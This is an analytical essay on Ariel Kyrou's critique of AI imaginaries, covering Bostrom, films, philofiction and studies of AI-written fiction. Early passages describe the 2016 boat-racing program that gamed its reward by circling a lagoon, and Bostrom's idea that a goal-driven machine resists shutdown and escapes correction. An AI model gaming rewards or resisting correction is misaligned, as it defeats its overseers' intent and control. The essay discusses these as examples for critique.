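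Kyrou's only substantial exchange about Bostrom's book, in the interview with Dufayet, leaves out its main subject, loss of control. Dufayet sums up the book's two major ethical risks as biopolitical abuses, including eugenics, and environmental disasters caused by the unlimited development of AI. Kyrou agrees and identifies them with his own two imaginaries. The book discusses both subjects, but less prominently. Bostrom describes selecting embryos as one slow route to greater intelligence. He also imagines a machine using up the Earth as raw material, but because it has a badly chosen goal that nobody can change any more. Kyrou also calls Bostrom a founder of the American transhumanist movement. Bostrom is Swedish and made his career at Oxford, and he founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with David Pearce, who is British.

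A better objection comes from the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whose book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017) Kyrou quotes in his 2018 text. Ganascia distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. In the technical sense, a machine is autonomous if it senses, decides and acts without human involvement. In the philosophical sense, an autonomous being sets its own rules and purposes. Ganascia says machines have only technical autonomy. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by collecting rewards, a human chooses what to reward and the machine can't change it.

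This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to become conscious and rebel, but not to Bostrom, whose machine causes harm by pursuing the goal it was given. A harmless case from 2016 shows how this happens. Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a program that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20% more than human players. Humans had chosen the reward, just as Ganascia says, but they chose one that the program could earn without finishing the race.

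Kyrou's best point is that people like Musk reduce intelligence to its most competitive form, something like IQ, and forget smell, dreams and the unconscious. This is fair as a description of human minds, but a machine could lack all of these and still plan better than we do, and its lack of empathy would make things worse. Critics do better to attack Bostrom's premises on grounds unrelated to religion. They can doubt that planning ability grows that far, that real AI systems pursue one fixed goal, or that any one system could get far enough ahead to escape correction.

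Kyrou doesn't rule out such machines. In 2018 he allowed that what had once seemed impossible was starting to seem conceivable, if only in the very long term. How long depends partly on whether Vinge was right that progress would run away because machines would help to build better machines, which would help even more. This premise requires neither merger nor immortality, and researchers can test it by measuring how much AI speeds up work on AI. A speed-up would leave less time to answer Bostrom's question, but it wouldn't show whether people can control the resulting systems. Nor would it by itself amount to a singularity, since the gains could level off.

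### Whether films steer the builders

Kyrou's argument also assumes that science fiction influences the people who build AI. Ganascia complains that scientists now take their justifications from science fiction, whereas writers used to take their ideas from science. Kyrou replies that science and science fiction have always influenced each other, and that the trouble starts when people confuse the two. Mutual influence is more plausible than one-way influence, but harder to test.

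Michaud (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle et science-fiction*, examined the question through some forty films about AI and robots, from *Alphaville* (1965) to *Chien 51* (2025). He labelled the technologies in them as technophobic, technophilic or ambivalent. He chose the films for the range of their themes rather than their audiences, so the sample includes television productions and some admittedly terrible films. He left out novels and video games.

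Michaud reports a nearly even split between the three classes, yet he concludes that most portrayals of AI in the sample are negative. He assigns 50 labels, with more than one for a few films: 19 technophobic, 16 ambivalent and 15 technophilic. Negative portrayals are a majority only if the ambivalent ones count as negative. Some labels are also doubtful. He labels *Upgrade* (2018) technophilic because an implant lets a paralysed man walk again, but by the end the implant has taken over his body. Michaud accepts that people can always dispute such choices, but a second person labelling the same films would have shown how often they do.

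Even if the labels were all correct, they would describe the films and not their effect. Michaud did not survey engineers, researchers or entrepreneurs. He proposes that some viewers remember the disaster, while future innovators remember the gadget and ignore the plot, but he gives no figures for either group. His examples of influence are mostly cases where fiction anticipated a technology. In 1953, for example, Isaac Asimov described a machine that turns speech into text, and such machines are now common. But Michaud notes that research on the problem also dates from the 1950s, so engineers may have developed them without Asimov's influence.

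The best evidence in his article on how audiences use science fiction comes from an older British study by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger, based on 20 focus groups and 45 interviews. People used science fiction with distance and humour when they discussed new technologies. Nanotechnology, which they linked to science fiction most often, worried them least. Genetically modified food worried them more, although it appears in fewer stories, and they explained their fears by citing real events such as health scandals. These findings challenge the view that frightening stories make people afraid, a view Kyrou shares when he writes about *sidération*.

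The evidence about the people who build AI consists only of individual cases. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has said that reading Kurzweil around 2000 shaped his expectations about when human-level AI would arrive. That supports Kyrou, though Kurzweil was writing forecasts, not fiction. But Kyrou himself observed in 2018 that Amazon and Apple were investing heavily in AI while their leaders showed hardly any sign of this godlike imaginary. If he was right, a company can build AI without it. Michaud presents his theory as groundwork for a later study of the people who design AI, and interviewing them would be a much better test than studying more films.

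## Fiction as a way to criticise and use AI

Kyrou is more interested in what fiction could do for everybody else than in how films have influenced engineers. In *Philofictions* (2024), he argues that stories can offer a way out of *sidération*, the paralysis he blames on stories of apocalypse, as long as they leave the future open. He uses three terms to sort these stories.

### Philofiction, schizofiction, effiction

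A *philofiction* is an openly fictional, philosophical work that widens the range of futures people can imagine. It can be a novel, film, television series, video game or art installation, but Kyrou requires it to drop the clichés of dominant opinion and question them. He also means the prefix to evoke the Greek for "friend" or "love". He thinks readers should love fiction for what it does to them, and the stories should be about friendship, including friendship with strangers, animals and plants. That is a lot of meaning for one word, and a bleak novel about lonely people could easily be philosophical without being friendly.

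A *schizofiction* is a story that passes itself off as the truth. Kyrou's examples are conspiracy theories, far-right populism and marketing storytelling, including Silicon Valley's. He told Dufayet that such stories damage our judgement by making us confuse reality with fiction.

An *effiction* is a fiction that has real effects on people's lives. The term covers lies as well as good novels, since both can change lives, and Kyrou says philofictions are "perhaps" the bright side of effictions. He counts a fiction as an effiction if people feel or notice a tangible change in how they live, act or relate to the world. This standard is easy to meet, because a reader can sincerely feel that a novel changed everything and still live as before.

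Kyrou says "philofiction" grew out of conversations in 2021 with the philosophers Dominique Quessada and Raphaël Liogier. He then discovered that the philosopher François Laruelle had used it in the title of a 2000 article, and that the philosopher Peter Szendy had used the near-identical "philosofictions" in the subtitle of a 2011 book on Kant and extraterrestrials. Kyrou traces "effiction" to Szendy's 2002 book on musicians' bodies. The writer Dominiq Jenvrey borrowed and reinterpreted the word in 2022, and Kyrou says he uses it more broadly than either of them.

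*The Matrix* (1999) shows how unstable this sorting is. Its hero can take a blue pill and stay in a comfortable simulation, or take a red one and see the real world, much like the prisoner who leaves the cave in Plato's allegory. Kyrou describes a young French far-right activist who loved the film, took "Redpill" as her pseudonym and believed in the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration. He suspects that she took the metaphor literally and swapped one illusion for another. Yet the film was always presented as fiction, so whether a story opens or closes the future depends partly on who is watching. Kyrou's terms therefore describe how people use a story at least as much as the story itself.

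### Robots that choose to die

The first chapter of *Philofictions* opens with *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), a short novel by the American writer Becky Chambers. It takes place on Panga, a moon whose people have learned to live within ecological limits. Long before the story starts, the factory robots became conscious, stopped work and left for the wilderness. A travelling monk, who serves tea and listens to people's troubles, meets Mosscap, a descendant of those robots, and the two become friends.

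Chambers's robots could have kept going indefinitely by replacing worn parts. Instead they let themselves break down, as animals do, and build new robots from the remains. Kyrou told Joignot that they fled the factories to experience real life, and therefore death.

Chambers writes about a being that could live more or less for ever but chooses not to, whereas the machines in most robot stories want to replace or outlive us. A reader might then ask why we assume that an intelligent being would always want more life. The novel also raises the question of what a machine is for once it works for nobody. Mosscap thinks it doesn't need a purpose, and tells the monk, who is good at a job but unhappy, that the monk doesn't need one either. This is very close to Kyrou's own view of employment, and he may sometimes call a novel a philofiction just because he agrees with it.

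Kyrou concedes that the book is almost a fairy tale, and calls it a parable that could encourage us to escape the abuses of technology. The book is a poor guide to real machines. Chambers says little about how the robots came to be allowed to leave their factories, and nobody knows how to build a machine with Mosscap's contentment. The novel also doesn't refute Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Chambers gives her robots one of the rare goals that don't, and makes that exception easy to picture.

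### Do stories change their readers?

Kyrou admits that his faith in imaginaries is a bet. He says his committed approach keeps him from contributing seriously to the academic debate about how fiction affects its audiences, but others have run experiments on this question.

His most visible example is Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), in which a dictatorship forces women to bear children. He pointed out to Joignot that feminists now regularly dress as handmaids to protest against anti-abortion laws in the United States. Atwood and the television series have clearly affected public life. But the protesters presumably opposed those laws already, so the story probably didn't change their minds. It gave them a costume that everyone recognises, which is useful in politics.

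The literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues tested whether climate fiction changes readers' minds in an experiment published in 2020. They randomly assigned people to read a story about climate change or to a control group, then asked their views on global warming. One of the stories, by Paolo Bacigalupi, is about drought in the American Southwest. Bacigalupi later developed the same material into *The Water Knife*, a novel Kyrou recommends, so the experiment was a fair test of the kind of fiction Kyrou has in mind. The climate stories moved several beliefs and attitudes slightly in the expected direction, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference when they asked again some weeks later.

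Fiction can have more lasting effects, though not ones Kyrou would welcome. The psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that false statements in a fictional story became more persuasive after a delay. Readers probably remembered the claims but forgot where they had read them. If so, an honest fiction can turn into something like a schizofiction in the reader's memory.

Claims that fiction improves people in general have less support. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a little literary fiction made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, but several later teams failed to reproduce the result.

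None of this settles the bet. Kyrou hopes that a great many stories will bring change over generations, and one short story is a weak test of that. But his claim is also hard to disprove, because the effects would appear only after generations. The science fiction novelist Romain Lucazeau rejects the project because he thinks literature has nothing to do with a political quest. Kyrou disagrees but says he respects this view. Experiments can't resolve their disagreement, since Lucazeau objects to the project's purpose and not to a prediction about its effects.

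### Poor author, excellent reader?

In *L’IA, autrice de SF minable mais lectrice épatante*, a conversation published in *Multitudes* 96, Kyrou and Jean Baret, a lawyer and science fiction novelist, call AI a lousy science fiction author but an amazing reader (Baret and Kyrou, 2024). They want people to try generative AI for what it can actually do, and to imagine, in the freest possible fiction, how we might live with it later. They ask for criticism that is neither technophile nor technophobic, and that takes account of machines that talk to us like a friend and apologise for their mistakes.

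Later experiments weaken the "lousy author" verdict, at least for short pieces. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published them in *Bot or not* (2026), in a Cambridge University Press journal. In the first study, 1,498 adults each read a story by a human or by an AI. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had. Readers found the AI writing better and more absorbing, by 6% and 8% according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave higher marks to anything they believed a human had written. Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite earlier research that similarly found readers were less likely to become absorbed in a story introduced as the work of an AI.

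In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five AI models. Readers who didn't know the source gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, which is effectively a tie. The AI stories were clearly ahead on only two of eleven measures, authenticity and elaboration. But the human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of mostly amateur work from Reddit, so the tie is weak evidence of how AI compares with professional writers.

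Two smaller tests did include professional writers. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) gave volunteers at an Italian public library two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The 18 people who rated all three, a tiny sample, gave Moravia's story 6.83 out of 10 and the AI stories 7.33 and 7.42. Moravia's story reminded one reader of an English author, apparently Nick Hornby, while the AI stories reminded people of Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence got a similar result, closer to Kyrou's own genre, in an informal blog quiz with eight stories of about 350 words.

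The most informative experiment, in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), tested expert and general readers separately. Three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes were asked for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The writers then compared one another's passages with the AI versions, without knowing which was which, and so did 516 college-educated general readers.

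When the researchers only prompted the models, the 28 trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of nearly eight to one, while general readers tended to prefer the AI's. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. After that, the trained readers also favoured the AI for quality, with an estimated 58% chance of choosing it, compared with 70% for general readers. The median cost was $81 per author.

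So in 2024 "lousy author" was a fair expert opinion of a chatbot answering a prompt, but it already underestimated the technology. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date. But none of these tests covers a novel, which is much harder to write than a 450-word passage.

Kyrou also wants more from fiction than high ratings. *SAGE* (2026) compares 100 short stories and finds AI close to human writers on emotion and psychology, but the gap is about twice as large on cultural critique and philosophical depth, the qualities a philofiction most needs. However, AI models scored the stories, and according to an earlier *SAGE* paper, the 20 AI stories came from open models, such as versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, which were not the best available.

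*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures how well stories sustain tension. After a rise in tension, *New Yorker* stories kept 52% of it on average and AI stories only 23%, because the models resolved uncertainties almost as soon as they introduced them. This is a problem for fiction that is supposed to leave the future open.

AI stories can also repeat one another, a problem that ratings of single stories can't reveal. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) sums up earlier research by calling AI literature "shallow and narrow", and one of the studies it covers found the same plot elements recurring from story to story. Many people could therefore each enjoy a different AI story and still come away with the same picture of the future.

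Readers and publishers also care whether a person or AI wrote a book. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI sold less. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI.

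In France, the Goncourt academy dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* from its 2026 prize list, partly because of suspected AI use. *Prix Fnac 2026* (24matins, 2026) reports that detectors had given conflicting results, but the academy's president said they all agreed, in *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (RTL, 2026). Orélien said that no sentence in the book came from a machine. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that his Quebec publisher later stopped reprinting it, citing traces of AI tools in the metadata of some of his files. Such traces don't show who wrote which sentences, so AI use remains a suspicion, and the case isn't evidence of how well AI writes.

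Whether AI is an "amazing reader" depends on the task. Tutone and colleagues also had an AI model mark their 200 stories. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, and its scores for surprise in the human stories were almost unrelated to human readers' scores. *Spoiler Alert* reports that EQ-Bench, a popular test in which an AI model marks fiction, also ranks leading AI systems above the *New Yorker*. Writers who want to know whether a story is good should ask a person. AI may well be excellent at more routine tasks that these tests don't cover, such as summarising a long draft or noticing that a character's eyes have changed colour.

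### Neuralink and the Culture

In May 2025 Kyrou gave a lecture at Orsay on whether the imaginaries of AI could be antidotes to its poisons. The announcement, in Centre d'Alembert's *De l'histoire passée aux perspectives futures* (2025), suggests returning to old stories about artificial beings, at least as far back as Hephaestus, the blacksmith god of the *Iliad*, and looking up the fiction that inspired the people who now impose AI on us. Kyrou also recommends philofictions and artists such as Hito Steyerl and Grégory Chatonsky, who "box up" algorithms (the French phrase also means to tease). In *Peut-on lire un roman co-écrit avec une IA ?*, Chatonsky describes co-writing with an AI as a loop of mutual influence in which nobody can say who is speaking. A novelist who tells readers this at least follows Kyrou's rule that fiction should be open about what it is.

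Kyrou chose Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, to show what the builders read. Musk dreams of connecting human brains to AI. According to the announcement, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks invented such an implant in his Culture series and treated it much more critically than Musk does.

Musk's Neuralink does have a link to Banks's Culture novels. Many of Banks's characters have a "neural lace", a mesh that grows in the brain and connects it to computers, and Musk was using the term publicly in 2016, the year he co-founded Neuralink. The general idea is older than Banks's novels, though. William Gibson's hackers were connecting their nervous systems to computers in *Neuromancer* (1984), three years before the first Culture novel was published.

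The phrase "much more critically" is only half right. In *Excession* (1996), a spaceship that collects instruments of torture presents the neural lace as the most refined one. The ship is an outcast because it reads people's minds without permission, which the Culture's other AIs consider shameful. But for most people in the Culture, a lace is an everyday convenience. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a woman's owner murders her, but a lace she doesn't know she has preserves her mind, and she gets a new body.

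The larger difference is the society around the device. The Culture has no money and no companies, whereas Neuralink is a private business. Kyrou told Dufayet that Musk has reduced this vision to a question of power. He also cited the deaths of more than a thousand animals in Neuralink's experiments since 2018, which former employees had described to Reuters. Banks's novels still help readers ask who could read or misuse an implant, and who could stop them.

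Banks's Culture novels are a much weaker antidote to the dream of superintelligence. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, and most of its people live long and very pleasant lives. Kyrou asks what we could do except adore machines that solve all our problems, but Banks's characters play games, make art, throw parties and take the machines for granted. Musk's admiration for the series is therefore not just a misreading. He knew the novels well enough to name SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in them, and he still built Neuralink.

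### Refusing AI

The announcement ends with a call to be *tout contre* AI, which means both "wholly against" and "right up against" it. The essayist Nicolas Bonanni accepts only the first meaning. His *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* (2025) replies to the sociologist Franck Cochoy, who, according to Bonanni, compared people who reject AI to racists and sexists.

Bonanni argues that "intelligence" covers at least four things: a store of knowledge, understanding, effective action and an ethical way of relating to one's surroundings. In his view, machines can store data and act effectively, but they don't understand or form ethical relations. He thinks that calling them intelligent reduces intelligence to calculation, just as liberal economics has long pictured people as calculating. He wants a world without capitalism and therefore without the technology that comes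 from its exploitation, and is happy to leave humanoid robots to science fiction. He also suspects that academics who defend AI are doing Silicon Valley's marketing.

The definition alone doesn't justify the refusal, because a machine that understands nothing can still be useful. Bonanni expects AI to take over more abilities that now seem strictly human unless research stops. His political argument is stronger because it would hold however clever the machines became. People who use a commercial chatbot support the company behind it by paying, providing data or just adding to its user numbers, even if they use it to write a critique.

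Kyrou shares much of this, including the hostility to extractive capitalism and to a narrow idea of intelligence. He replies, in effect, that AI is already everywhere, so we should try it, criticise it and keep it at a distance. This is a good reason for a critic to experiment, because someone who has never used a chatbot may not grasp the appeal of a machine that apologises. But it doesn't justify everyone using AI daily, and "tout contre" gives no guidance on when to stop.

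Bonanni's rule is clearer but hard to follow consistently, since he published his own letter in an online magazine. People can also refuse AI for some tasks and not others. A novelist who shares Kyrou's aims has good reason to use AI to check a draft but not to invent the story, because the plots it produces are so narrow.
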